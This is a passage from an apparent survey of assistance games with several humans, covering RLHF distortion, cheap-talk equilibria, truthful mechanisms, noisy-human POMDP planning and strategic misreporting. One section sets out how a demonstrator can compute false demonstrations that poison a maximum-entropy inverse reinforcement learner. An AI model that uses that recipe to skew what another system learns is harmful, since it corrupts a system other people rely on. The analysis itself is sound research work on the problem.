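Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to people's preferences. In RLHF, many people each compare pairs of answers, a single reward function is fitted to all the comparisons, and training then steers the model towards answers with a high reward. Gölz and colleagues assume that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers by the Boltzmann rule, with the same β for everyone. If each user makes only one comparison, then with many possible answers no method can guarantee a distortion below

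(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.53 for β = 5.

The proof relies on a small group with intense preferences. Suppose that β = 5 and that 2.5% of users value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The small group picks A in 99.3% of comparisons and the large group in just under 49%, so overall A wins half the time. All the other pairs are even as well, yet A's average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other answer. The small group's preference is a hundred times as strong as the large group's, but their probability of choosing A can't exceed 100%.

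An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest distortion that the bound allows. Two hypothetical players each propose a policy, which is scored by how often people prefer its answers to the other's. The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility, which limits how much lower its own average utility can be. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF does worse, with a distortion of at least about β for large β, even if training can change the model without restriction.

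In practice, training keeps the model close to its starting point, which can make the distortion of RLHF grow exponentially with β. RLHF fits a single reward function to all the comparisons, so it fits the pairs that people compare often better than the rest. If the starting model hardly ever gives the answer that dominates the data, the trained model will mostly give other answers, which the reward function may have ranked in the wrong order.

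These losses come from pooling a few choices from each of many people. If the assistant could tell users apart and each answered the same questions many times, it could work out everyone's utility differences and find the option with the best average, because everyone in the model has the same β. If β varied between people, even unlimited data would not be enough. Suppose ten groups of equal size each value only their own favourite among ten options. One group values its favourite at 1 and chooses carelessly, while the others value theirs at 0.001 and have a β a thousand times as high. The groups' behaviour is the same whichever of them has the strong preference. An assistant that has to do well whichever group that is can do no better than pick at random, which gets it about a tenth of the best average utility.

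## What several humans can credibly tell one assistant

If behaviour can't show whose preferences are stronger, the assistant could ask. Ana can say that her wish is strong, and Finn can say that he cares three times as much as Eva. Economists call such messages cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending them and they bind nobody. The assistant can rely on such a message only to the extent that people for whom it would be false don't want to send it.

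### Ana's free messages

Suppose Ana can send the assistant any message before it chooses between X and Y. If the assistant chooses X with probability q(m) after message m, sending m is worth 4q(m) to her if she wants X strongly and q(m) if she wants it weakly. Either way, she prefers the message that makes X most likely. In equilibrium, all the messages she ever sends must therefore lead to X with the same probability.

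Ana's messages must in fact never lead to X. The assistant chooses X only if it assigns a probability of at least 1/3 to a strong wish. If every message sometimes led to X, that probability would have to be at least 1/3 after every message. But the probabilities after the different messages, weighted by how often Ana sends each one, average to the prior of 0.3. So the assistant always chooses Y. Ana gets nothing, Ben gets 2, and welfare is 2, the same as if Ana couldn't speak.

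Allowing more messages doesn't change this, since the argument holds for any number of them. If the prior were 0.4, the assistant would choose X whatever she said, by the same argument. Welfare would be 2.2, compared with a first-best value of 2.8.

Talk can't reveal Ana's type here because both types want the same response. In the version of the game where a weak Ana loses 1 from X, a free message separates the types as well as the free button did, and a penalty of 1.5 for pressing the button also separates them.

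### Speaking in intervals

In cases between these extremes, each type wants a different response, but every type wants a little more than the listener would choose. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a speaker can convey in such cases. In its best-known example, the speaker knows a number θ, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and sends a message to the listener, who then chooses a number y. The listener loses (y − θ)² and the speaker loses (y − θ − b)², so she always wants y to be higher than he does by a fixed bias b. The message doesn't directly affect either loss.

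The sender would add b to the truth if the receiver believed every number she named. If he subtracted b to correct for this, she would add more. So exact reports are never an equilibrium when b is above zero. In every equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and reveals only which interval θ is in, and the receiver chooses the midpoint of that interval.

The boundaries follow from the sender's incentives. If θ lies exactly on a boundary, she must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so θ + b must be halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. N intervals that grow in this way fit between 0 and 1 only if

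2bN(N − 1) < 1

Garrido-Merchán applies this condition to several values of the bias b. If b = 0.05, three intervals fit, since 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6, but four do not, since 0.1 × 4 × 3 = 1.2. If b = 0.1, only two fit, and if b is 0.25 or more, the sender can convey nothing.

For b = 0.05, the three intervals are 0 to 0.133, 0.133 to 0.467, and 0.467 to 1. The receiver responds with 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733, respectively. A sender with θ = 0.4 would like 0.45. The middle message gives her 0.3, which is 0.15 too low, and the highest gives her 0.733, which is 0.283 too high, so she sends the middle message, which is true. She stays honest because the gaps between the responses prevent her from exaggerating slightly. The receiver's average loss falls from 0.083 without messages to 0.016.

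Sobel and Crawford also show, under some further assumptions, that before the sender learns θ both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. In that equilibrium, the receiver does better the more similar the two players' preferences are. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that interval equilibria exist, but they supplied a sound proof of the theorem.

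A multi-principal assistance game can have this form. Suppose an assistant sets the heating in a house that Gita and Hugo share. Gita's ideal level is θ, which only she knows, and she loses (y − θ)² if the assistant chooses y. Hugo loses 0.1 for each unit of heat. The assistant maximizes the sum of their rewards, which is highest at y = θ − 0.05. Gita therefore has a bias of 0.05 towards more heat and can choose among at most three meaningful messages. If Hugo lost 0.5 per unit instead, her bias would be 0.25 and the assistant would set the heating to 0.25 whatever she said. Gita's preferences are the same in both cases, but how precisely she can describe them depends on how much Hugo dislikes heat.

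With one human and a shared payoff, b is zero and the condition holds for any number of intervals, so the assistant can believe an exact report of θ. If the human can put θ into words, her first message removes the assistant's uncertainty and leaves an ordinary MDP.

Even then, communication isn't guaranteed. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a sender sees which of two equally likely states the world is in, and both players earn 1 if the receiver's action matches it. They earn 0.5 on average without messages and 1 with an informative code. But in another equilibrium, which economists call babbling, the sender's messages are unrelated to the state and the receiver ignores them. Two learning programs that end up with an unused channel may therefore have reached an equilibrium, and a wider channel would not help. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, but when the players share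 a payoff, both would prefer an informative code.

### When everyone knows the same fact

When several senders know the same fact, an assistant can sometimes check one person's claims against another's. Suppose Gita and Hugo both know how much a building needs to spend on repairs, and both want to spend more than the assistant does. The assistant could believe the lower of the two figures they report. If Hugo tells the truth, Gita can't raise the figure the assistant believes by exaggerating, and understating would only lower it, so she does best to tell the truth too.

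In a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (1999) points out two weaknesses of this scheme. The senders could agree beforehand to exaggerate by the same amount, and neither would then gain by being the only one to return to the truth. The scheme also fails if each sender has even a tiny chance of being mistaken about the fact. Battaglini proves that when the fact is a single number, no equilibrium with truthful reports from both senders survives such mistakes.

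If the fact has two parts, there is a much better method. Suppose the building needs r spent on the roof and h on the heating. Gita wants to spend one unit more than r on the roof but agrees about the heating. Hugo wants to spend one unit more than h on the heating but agrees about the roof. A third tenant, Ida, hasn't inspected the building and wants to spend one unit less than needed on each. If everyone's loss is the squared distance from their ideal, the assistant maximises the sum of rewards by spending exactly r on the roof and h on the heating.

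The assistant should ask Gita only about the heating and Hugo only about the roof. Gita wants what the assistant wants on heating, and her answer doesn't affect the roof budget, where she and the assistant disagree. She therefore has no reason to lie, and neither does Hugo. This would be true even if their biases were a thousand times larger.

The biases don't have to line up with the two budgets. In general, the assistant lets each sender's report move its decision only along a line at right angles to that sender's bias. On that line, the sender and the assistant prefer the same point. Battaglini (2002) concludes that with more than one sender and more than one dimension, full revelation is generically possible however large the conflict. Since the two reports concern different things, they can't contradict each other, and occasional mistakes do no harm. With squared losses, the senders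 also can't gain by colluding.

The method requires the two biases to point along different lines. In an assistance game where Gita and Hugo were the only humans and had equal squared losses, the assistant's target would be halfway between their ideals. Their biases relative to that target would then point in opposite directions along the same line, so the method would fail. It works in the example because Ida's reward also counts.

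It also relies on every pair of reports describing a possible state. If the range of states is limited, two reports may together describe an impossible one, and the assistant must decide whom to disbelieve. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) therefore revisited the question for general state spaces.

### When each person knows only their own taste

In an assistance game, each human's private information is their own preferences. Hugo doesn't know how warm Gita likes the house, so the assistant can't ask him instead of her, and if their tastes are independent, it can't use his answers to check hers. Kawamura (2007), in *Constrained Communication with Multiple Agents*, draws a similar distinction between Battaglini's senders, who resemble experts with different agendas, and his own, who resemble citizens in a public consultation.

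The model in Kawamura (2008), *Communication for Public Goods*, is effectively a multi-principal assistance game. Each of n people has an ideal level θ_i for something shared, such as the pace of a lecture. The ideals are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and person i loses (y − θ_i)² if the decision-maker chooses y. Everyone sends the decision-maker a message, which has no direct effect on rewards. She cannot commit to a rule beforehand, and after hearing the messages she maximises the sum of everyone's rewards. Her best choice is the average of her estimates of the ideals.

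With one person there is no conflict, but with two or more, averaging gives almost everyone a reason to exaggerate. If the decision-maker believes and averages reports from two people, Gita, whose ideal is 0.7, does best by overstating it. She expects the other person to report 0.5 on average, so saying 0.7 gives an expected decision of 0.6, while saying 0.9 gives 0.7. With ten people, an honest report would move the expected decision only to 0.52. She would have to say 2.5 to get 0.7, so she says 1, the highest believable figure, and gets 0.55. People with ideals below 0.5 exaggerate in the other direction, and only someone at exactly 0.5 has no reason to. Kawamura proves that full revelation is therefore impossible with two or more people.

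What survives is again a division into intervals, but with a different pattern. Sobel and Crawford's sender always wants more, so her highest message is the vaguest. In Kawamura's model, the temptation grows with distance from the average, so the extreme messages are vague at both ends and the moderate ones are precise. Suppose each person can say "slower", "about right" or "faster". A person on the boundary must expect the two neighbouring messages to miss her ideal by the same amount. Solving for this puts the boundaries at 1/2 ± 1/(8n − 2):

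| People | Ideals that lead to "about right" | Gain from a yes-or-no question | Gain from the finest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 to 0.667 | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.429 to 0.571 | 75% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.487 to 0.513 | 75% | 77% |
| 100 | 0.499 to 0.501 | 75% | 75% |

The last two columns give the welfare gained from communication as a percentage of the gain from knowing everyone's ideal exactly. With 100 people, hardly anyone says "about right", so the three messages are in effect two. The finest equilibrium has infinitely many messages, but with ten people, all except the two outermost are sent only by people whose ideals lie between 0.487 and 0.513. As the number of people grows, each person can credibly say little more than "faster" or "slower".

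A yes-or-no question achieves three quarters of the possible gain for any number of people, because they can't use it to overstate how strongly they agree. With 100 people, no finer question would do noticeably better. These figures depend on squared losses and evenly spread ideals, but Kawamura shows that an informative equilibrium with two messages exists for any number of people.

However, the decision-maker can't choose the question freely. Suppose she asks two people whether they would like a pace above 0.8 and takes their answers literally. Someone who says yes can expect a decision of 0.7, and someone who says no can expect 0.45, so everyone whose ideal is above 0.575 does better by saying yes. In equilibrium, "yes" means "above 0.5", whatever number the question mentions.

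A plain-language summary of this research, *Kohei Kawamura on designing and interpreting customer reviews*, applies it to online ratings. Ratings on a five-star scale cluster at one and five stars, as the theory predicts for large crowds, and YouTube replaced its five stars with a choice between "like" and "dislike". Exaggeration is only one possible explanation for the clustering, because people with mild opinions may not bother to write reviews.

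Kawamura's 2007 paper adds that exaggeration can sometimes offset an ordinary bias. Suppose two people each want 0.1 more than the decision-maker thinks right for them, and the decision-maker has to treat them equally. One of them, for whom 0.3 would be right, wants 0.4. If she honestly reports 0.3, averaging that with the other person's expected 0.5 already raises the decision to 0.4, so she has no reason to lie.

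### Rules that make honesty safe

So far the assistant has responded to each message in whatever way was best at the time. It could instead commit in advance to a rule under which honesty is always safe, but Allan Gibbard's theorems limit what such rules can do. In the procedures he studied, each person chooses a strategy and the combination determines the outcome. He called such a procedure straightforward if each person, whatever their preferences, has a strategy that does at least as well as any other no matter what the other people do. In 1973 he proved that a straightforward procedure without chance either has at most two possible outcomes or lets one person decide. In 1978 he extended the result to procedures that use chance.

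Fickinger and colleagues apply the 1978 theorem to an assistant that watches one demonstration from each human and then acts. Each demonstration plays the part of a vote, and the outcome is a lottery over what the assistant may do. Apart from strategies that are best only for a knife-edge set of preferences, the theorem says that a straightforward procedure must be a random mixture of two kinds of rule:

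- Duple rules allow only two possible outcomes.
- Unilateral rules let one human choose from a fixed set of lotteries, whatever the others do.

For Eva and Finn's day trip, an assistant could toss a coin and book the winner's favourite trip. Neither can gain by lying, but the assistant never books the park, so with k = 1 the expected sum is 0.6 instead of 0.8. The assistant could instead draw two of the three trips at random, hold a vote between them and toss a coin if the vote is tied. Again, neither can gain by lying, but Eva and Finn disagree about every pair, so the vote always ties, each trip is equally likely and the expected sum is 0.67. Neither rule compares how much Eva would gain with how much Finn would lose, which is necessary to maximise the sum of their rewards.

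Ana and Ben's game already has only two outcomes, so a vote between X and Y is straightforward. But Ana votes for X whether her wish is strong or weak, so the assistant learns nothing new from her honest vote.

The theorem concerns whether honesty is safe whatever the others do, so it doesn't rule out Kawamura's yes-or-no question, where honesty is best only on average, given what people expect of one another. It also assumes that people may have any preferences. If everyone has one ideal level and dislikes other levels more the further away they are, nobody gains by lying when the assistant chooses the median report. With ideals of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the median is 0.4, and the person at 0.9 can't raise it by saying 1. But an assistant that used these reports to maximise the sum of Kawamura's rewards would choose their average, 0.5, and the incentive to exaggerate would return. Fickinger and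 colleagues don't rely on such restrictions, because rewards for real tasks often have several peaks. They also set aside payments between the humans and the assistant.

### A stake in one's own demonstration

Fickinger and colleagues look instead for situations where lying is costly in itself. Someone who demonstrates a task also lives with the result of the demonstration. If she does the task badly to influence the assistant, she loses some of the reward she could have earned. They therefore suppose that human i maximises

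β × R_i(her own demonstration) + E[R_i(what the assistant then does)]

Here β measures how much she cares about her own demonstration relative to the assistant's later behaviour. It is a different parameter from the β in models of noisy choice.

Suppose that all rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M, and that each human and the assistant take one action each. A human who gives a demonstration worse than her best one loses at least β. She can gain at most M by influencing the assistant, because that is the largest possible difference in reward between its actions. So if β is greater than M, she does best to demonstrate what she really likes, whatever rule the assistant uses and whatever the other humans do. Gibbard's theorem no longer applies because people now care about the demonstration itself.

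Fickinger and colleagues define M as the largest reward for a single step but state the result for any number of steps. If the assistant acts for T steps, its behaviour can be worth up to T × M to a human, so this simple argument works only if β is greater than that. When rewards are not whole numbers, Fickinger and colleagues instead require β to be greater than M divided by the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and a lower one. For Eva, whose rewards are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, this gives β > 0.6/0.2 = 3.

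A much smaller stake may be enough to keep Eva honest under a particular rule. Suppose Eva and two other people each demonstrate one trip, and the assistant books the trip with the most demonstrations, breaking ties at random. If the others demonstrate the park and the museum and Eva honestly demonstrates the lake, the three trips tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. If she demonstrates the park instead, the park wins and she gets 0.4. By lying, she gains 0.067 from the assistant's choice but loses 0.2 × β on her own trip, so she benefits only if β is below 1/3.

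Fickinger and colleagues extend this comparison to all possible rewards that add up to 1. With β = 0, a third of them give a voter a reason to lie, because her second choice is worth more to her than the tie. With β = 1, a ninth do. In their simulated grid world, β had to exceed 100 before the human who was free to mislead the assistant had reason to be honest, and welfare then rose significantly.

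A human also loses more by repeatedly choosing against her own preferences when the demonstration period is longer. In their earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues let each human choose for T rounds before the assistant makes a single choice. Eva loses at least 0.2 each round she doesn't choose the lake, and the assistant's choice can't be worth more than 0.6 to her. So if T is above 30, she does better by always choosing the lake than by choosing it less than 90% of the time.

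These conditions are hard for a useful assistant to meet. If it learns from an afternoon's work and then acts for years, its behaviour matters far more to people than their demonstrations do, so β is small. Even if the demonstrations were honest, the assistant would never see Eva or Finn choose the park. Such a stake would not make Ana more credible, because she would honestly demonstrate X whichever type of wish she had.

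### Finding a useful conversation

Even when informative equilibria exist, the assistant may be unable to find them. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2023) studies a single sender with finitely many types and a receiver with finitely many actions. Finding some equilibrium is trivial, since babbling is always one. But it is NP-hard to find the highest payoff the sender can get in any equilibrium, or the highest total for both players, even to within a certain constant. It is also NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium is better for the receiver than ignoring the sender.

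The last of these results carries over to assistance games if the humans' types may be correlated. As in Farina and colleagues' game, a second human who can't speak or act can make up the difference between the two players' rewards, so the assistant has exactly the receiver's payoff. This human must have the same type as the sender. Deciding whether the assistant can gain anything by listening is therefore NP-hard.

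The difficulty arises because the sender can't commit to a plan for her messages. In a related model called Bayesian persuasion, she chooses in advance how her messages will depend on her type and can't change the plan later. Linear programming, a standard method, then finds the best plan quickly. Ana, for example, could commit to saying "strong" whenever her wish is strong and 6/7 of the time when it is weak. The assistant would then be just willing to choose X after hearing "strong", as in the informative equilibrium at a price of 0.5. If it did, Ana would get X 90% of the time and an expected reward of 1.8, instead of the 0 she gets from cheap talk. Ben's would fall from 2 to 0.2, so their total would remain 2. Without the commitment, Ana would say "strong" every time, and the assistant would go back to choosing Y.

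Even without commitment, the sender's best equilibrium is sometimes easy to compute. Babichenko and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for finding it when the number of types is fixed, and a linear-time method when the receiver has only two actions, as in Ana and Ben's game. They leave open whether a polynomial-time method exists for three or any larger fixed number of actions.

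## Treating the humans as noisy but not strategic

The assistant learns nothing from Ana's free messages because she chooses them to influence its decision. Most systems that learn from people are designed as if nobody does this. In such a model, human i follows a fixed policy π_i(a_i | s, θ_i), which gives the probability of each of her actions in each state for each possible type. She may make mistakes, as a Boltzmann-rational human does, but she doesn't adjust her behaviour to what the assistant will infer from it. The assistant is then the only decision-maker, so its problem is a POMDP again, even if the humans want different things.

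### Making the humans part of the environment

The assistant's POMDP has these parts:

- The hidden state is (s, θ_1, …, θ_N). The assistant sees s but not the types.
- An action is one of the assistant's own actions, a^R.
- The humans take the actions a = (a_1, …, a_N) with probability π_1(a_1 | s, θ_1) × … × π_N(a_N | s, θ_N). The world then moves to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, a^R), and the types stay as they are.
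- The assistant observes a and s′.
- The reward is W(R_1, …, R_N), averaged over what the humans might do.

The hidden state and a^R now determine the probability of everything that can happen next, as a POMDP requires. Malik and colleagues explain that this fails when a human plans for changes in the robot's belief, because the probabilities of her actions then depend on the robot's plan for later steps. The environment therefore changes whenever that plan changes.

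After each round of actions, the assistant revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ_1, …, θ_N) ∝ b(θ_1, …, θ_N) × π_1(a_1 | s, θ_1) × … × π_N(a_N | s, θ_N)

If the types are independent at the start, this splits into a separate update for each human:

b_i′(θ_i) ∝ b_i(θ_i) × π_i(a_i | s, θ_i)

The probabilities π_i are part of the model, so beliefs no longer depend on anyone's strategy. The problem is also smaller, because the assistant compares only its own actions, whereas the coordinator had to consider combinations of everyone's decision rules.

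Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the humans' actions are independent given the state and the types. Suppose Gita and Hugo both turn up the heating because a neighbour has warned them of a frost. If the assistant doesn't know about the warning, it will overestimate how much heat each of them likes. Both errors are in the same direction, so they don't cancel when the assistant adds up the rewards.

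The policies can also depend on the past. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the user's policy takes as input the whole conversation so far, which becomes part of the state. A human may therefore react to anything the assistant has done, as long as she doesn't react to what it plans to do.

### Planning for the assistant alone

Solving this POMDP exactly is usually too slow, so most systems approximate the solution. A common method, QMDP, assumes that all the types will become known after the next action. It computes the value Q(s, a^R; θ) of each assistant action for each combination of types θ, as in an MDP, and picks the action with the highest average value under the current belief.

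QMDP assigns no value to gathering information, because it assumes the information will arrive anyway. In the earlier example with two rooms, a guess was worth 0 and a sensor reading was worth up to 0.70. If the planner can also wait without penalty and γ is 0.9, QMDP values waiting at 0.9, because it assumes the planner will know the right room one step later. It values a sensor reading at 0.9 minus the penalty for taking one, so the planner waits forever and learns nothing. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls the approximation optimistic and rarely tight, although it is exact in games where the human's first action fully reveals what she wants.

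Another method draws one goal at random from the belief and follows the best policy for it. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares this with QMDP in a puzzle with doors, keys and gems. QMDP is safer when the quickest route to the most likely goal would put another goal out of reach, because it keeps both reachable. But in one problem where the system inferred the wrong goal, QMDP failed, while sampling sometimes helped because it didn't always act on that goal.

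Tree search instead simulates the future. The planner draws types from its belief, simulates humans acting according to π_i, and averages the total reward that follows each of its own actions. If it also updates its belief inside the simulation, it can find that taking a sensor reading increases the expected total reward. *AssistanceZero* plans this way for one human.

The number of humans affects these methods differently. QMDP requires solving an MDP for every combination of types, so ten humans with five types each require 9,765,625 MDPs. If there is only one decision and W is a plain sum, the assistant can average each person's reward separately, using only 50 numbers per action. This shortcut fails over several steps because the best later action depends on everybody's type at once. Sampling types at random avoids listing the combinations, but a search tree still branches on every combination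 of human actions. With four actions each, three humans produce 64 branches per step and ten produce more than a million.

### From hidden goals to conversations

Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal MDP already gave the human a fixed policy. Researchers in shared autonomy, where a person and a robot control a machine together, used the same idea. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) treated the user's goal as the hidden state and estimated it from her inputs, which they modelled as noisy but goal-directed. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) notes that their planning method, hindsight optimisation, is also called QMDP.

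Earlier systems mostly predicted the user's goal before helping. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) points out that a confident prediction may not be possible until the user has almost finished. A planner that averages over goals can help sooner by making movements that suit several of them. In the 2015 user study, people finished faster and with less input using this kind of planner than using a method that blended their commands with a prediction. Their ratings were mixed, though, because some disliked giving up control, which the model's reward for reaching the goal didn't account for.

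Later work modeled the fixed human in more detail. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that only gives advice. It adds hidden parameters for the person's biases, so the assistant can avoid mistaking a systematic error for a preference. The household helper in *NOPA* (2023) infers a goal from past actions, takes the first step of a plan to help, and then infers the goal again. *Rational Clarification* applies the method to conversation. Its assistant is optimal only for the user model it plans with, so the paper tests it on simulated users who behave differently from that model.

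All these systems assist one person. Extending the equations to several people takes little work, but few builders seem to have done it. The review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reports that many assistants based on large language models are still designed for a single user. Their chat formats typically put all human input under one "user" role, and their training commonly reduces people's feedback to a single score, without representing users' separate aims and authority.

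### Ana presses out of habit

In the game with the free button, suppose the assistant assumes that Ana presses with probability 0.9 if her wish is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. With a prior of 0.3 that her wish is strong, a press raises that probability to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66. If she doesn't press, it falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.56), or about 0.05. The assistant should choose X when the probability is above 1/3, so it chooses X after a press and Y otherwise.

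| Ana's wish | Button | Probability | Assistant's choice | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | pressed | 0.27 | X | 4 |
| strong | not pressed | 0.03 | Y | 2 |
| weak | pressed | 0.14 | X | 1 |
| weak | not pressed | 0.56 | Y | 2 |

If the assumption is right, expected welfare is 2.40. The first-best value is 2.6, and an assistant that ignored the button would get 2. But if Ana knows how the assistant responds, she presses the button regardless of what she wants, and welfare falls to 1.90, as before, which is lower than if the assistant had ignored her.

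Suppose the assistant serves many households, and a share q of the Anas are strategic. Average welfare is 2.40 − 0.50q, which is more than 2 when q is below 0.8. Up to that share, the assistant would gain nothing from a better model. Knowing q would correct the probability it assigns to a strong wish after a press, but it would still choose X because that probability would still be above 1/3.

The assistant can't tell from the press rate alone whether q is too high. Its model predicts that 41% of Anas will press. If 80% of them are strategic, about 88% will press, but the rate would be the same if all of them acted out of habit and 97% had strong wishes. The assistant should ignore the button if most Anas are strategic, but choose X after a press if nearly all wishes are strong.

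Observing the same Ana repeatedly doesn't help either. If she presses in three separate rounds, the assistant's probability that her wish is strong rises from 0.66 to 0.90 to 0.98. A strategic Ana with a weak wish would also press all three times, so the assistant would become more confident that her wish is strong when it is weak.

Noise alone does not restore the reduction to a POMDP. In Malik and colleagues' method, the noisy human weighs her options by values that include the assistant's later response. Suppose Ana does this with β = 1 and expects the assistant to choose X after a press and Y otherwise. She presses 98% of the time when her wish is strong and 73% of the time when it is weak. The probability of a strong wish after a press is then 0.37, so the assistant should still choose X, and welfare is 2.08. With β = 2, she presses 88% of the time when her wish is weak, the probability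 of a strong wish after a press is just under 1/3, and the assistant should ignore the button. She would then have no reason to press, so the assistant again has to solve for her behaviour and its own together.

### Why several noisy humans are harder to learn from than one

Fickinger and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Chan and others for a single human who isn't strategic. In each round, she suggests an option and then the robot picks one. If she is more likely to suggest her best option than any other, the robot can pick whichever option she has suggested most often so far. Its total expected loss then stays finite however long the game goes on.

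With several people, the most common suggestion may not have the largest sum. For Eva and Finn with k = 1, the best trip is the park, though it is neither's favourite. If both choose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the park gets 35% of their combined choices and the lake and the museum get 33% each, so a robot that copies the most common choice books the park. With a higher β, Eva and Finn choose more carefully, but above about 2.4 the lake and the museum are each chosen more often than the park, so the robot books one of them and does worse. At β = 5, the lake and the museum get 37% each and the park gets 26%.

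Fickinger and colleagues proved a contrast between one perfectly reliable human and several, which is the limit of this effect as β goes to infinity. The robot's loss in that limit comes from lacking information about how much people like their second choices, which mistakes would have supplied. Noise can't be the cause, because the humans make no mistakes there. At β = 50, Eva picks the park about once for every 22,000 times she picks the lake, so even an assistant given the value of β would need a very long time to learn that the park is a good compromise.

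### An attack on inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way of learning a reward from demonstrations, describes each trajectory τ by its feature counts φ(τ), such as the number of steps spent on each kind of ground. It assumes that the demonstrator's total reward is a sum of these counts with weights ω, and that a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(φ(τ) · ω). Fickinger and colleagues consider a robot that pools the demonstrations of N people and fits a single ω to all of them. At the best fit, the expected feature counts of the learned behaviour equal the average counts in the demonstrations.

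This gives a strategic demonstrator a simple recipe. If f_i is the list of feature counts she would like the robot to have, she should aim for

φ(τ_i) = N f_i − Σ_{j≠i} φ(τ_j)

Suppose two people each demonstrate 40 steps. The first person wants the robot to spend 20 steps on grass, and the second person's trajectory spends 10 there. If the first person demonstrates 20 steps on grass, the average is 15. If she demonstrates 30, the average is the 20 she wants. If she wanted 30, the formula would give 50, but she has only 40 steps, so she would spend them all on grass and bring the average to 25. In general, she chooses the possible trajectory whose counts have the smallest squared distance from those given by the formula.

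A computer can find the right false demonstration in polynomial time, even though the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Fickinger and colleagues avoid searching through trajectories by working with the probability of being in each state and taking each action at each time. The feature counts are linear in these probabilities, and so are the constraints that keep the probabilities consistent with how the world moves between states. Finding the demonstration is therefore a least-squares problem with linear constraints.

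One test of this used a 5 × 6 grid with three features and 40 steps. One demonstrator's weights on the features were 0.9, 1 and 0. She did best by demonstrating honestly when the other person cared only about the first feature. But when the other person cared only about the third, which was worth nothing to her, the solver found a trajectory that was better for her than her honest one. The solver ran very quickly.

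The attack matches feature counts, which is only a proxy for the demonstrator's goal of getting a high reward from the robot's behaviour, and the solution is called an approximate best response in the first of the two papers. The least-squares solution may also be a randomised plan, and a single trajectory drawn from it can have different counts. The demonstrator also has to know the learning method and what the others demonstrated. These limits make perfect manipulation harder, but she needs much less information to see that she should exaggerate.

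### Does a large group keep people honest?

If one person among thousands can hardly change the outcome, she has little to gain by misleading the assistant. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) gives economists a precise version of this idea. It requires that honesty be approximately the best policy in a large enough market, where participants take prices or similar statistics as given. Honesty has to be a good policy only against how the other participants will probably behave, whereas stricter definitions judge it against everything they might conceivably do.

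In a market, a buyer who can't affect the price still determines what she gets by what she reports, so lying can leave her with the wrong goods. But when the decision is shared and Gita can't affect the heating, her report makes no difference to her, so any report, honest or not, is approximately optimal.

Misreporting can also cause a large collective error even when each person gains little from it. Suppose 100 people share a heating level between 0 and 1, and each person's loss is the squared distance between the level and their ideal. Sixty of them want 0.6 and forty want 0. The assistant assumes their reports are honest and chooses the average, which is 0.36 if everyone is honest. If one person who wants 0.6 reports 1, the level rises to 0.364 and that person's loss falls by only 0.0019. If all sixty report 1, the level rises to 0.6, and the average loss across the 100 people rises from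 0.086 to 0.144.

Large groups help much more when lying itself carries some penalty. If a false report lowered each person's reward by just 0.002, all sixty would do better to be honest. Fickinger and colleagues rely on each person having a stake in their own demonstration. That stake can therefore be much smaller in a large group, as long as no single demonstration has much influence. This condition holds for averages of bounded reports but not for some methods of learning from human feedback.

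### How often people strategise

Perhaps most people don't think about the assistant's conclusions at all. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with 750 people and a music player. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. They also told some that the algorithm mainly tracked likes and dislikes, some that it tracked listening time, and the rest nothing about what it tracked.

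Participants who heard about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, and those who heard about listening time rated 6.4. The promise of recommendations added 3.6 ratings and 3 quick skips per person, with a larger effect on frequent Spotify users, who presumably had more to gain. Older participants adapted as well as younger ones. We would not expect any of these results if people followed a fixed policy that ignored how the assistant learns.

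One result fits less well. If people adapted to the algorithm to get better recommendations, the description of the algorithm should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that it did, which they call surprising. They suggest this is because participants already believed that likes matter most.

When asked about their own apps, 47% of participants described clearly strategic behaviour, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. ChatGPT classified the answers, its classifications varied considerably between runs, and the sample was not representative. If 47% of Anas pressed regardless of what they wanted, the assistant would still reach a welfare of about 2.17 by keeping its model. This is only an illustration, since choosing music is very different from competing with a housemate over a shared decision.

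The participants also had nobody to compete with. Many strategised to help the algorithm, like the human who makes one paperclip and one staple. One disliked a song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music. Others held back likes so that the algorithm wouldn't play them too many similar songs. An assistant that assumes people don't strategise can misread even a person who shares its goal, as the robot in the block-building game did when it assumed the human was building alone.

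The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that people's behaviour is independent of the algorithm, but it can't show how often they would mislead an assistant at someone else's expense. People's limited foresight probably protects an assistant from the least-squares attack, but it offers less protection against Ana, who only has to notice that a press gets her X.

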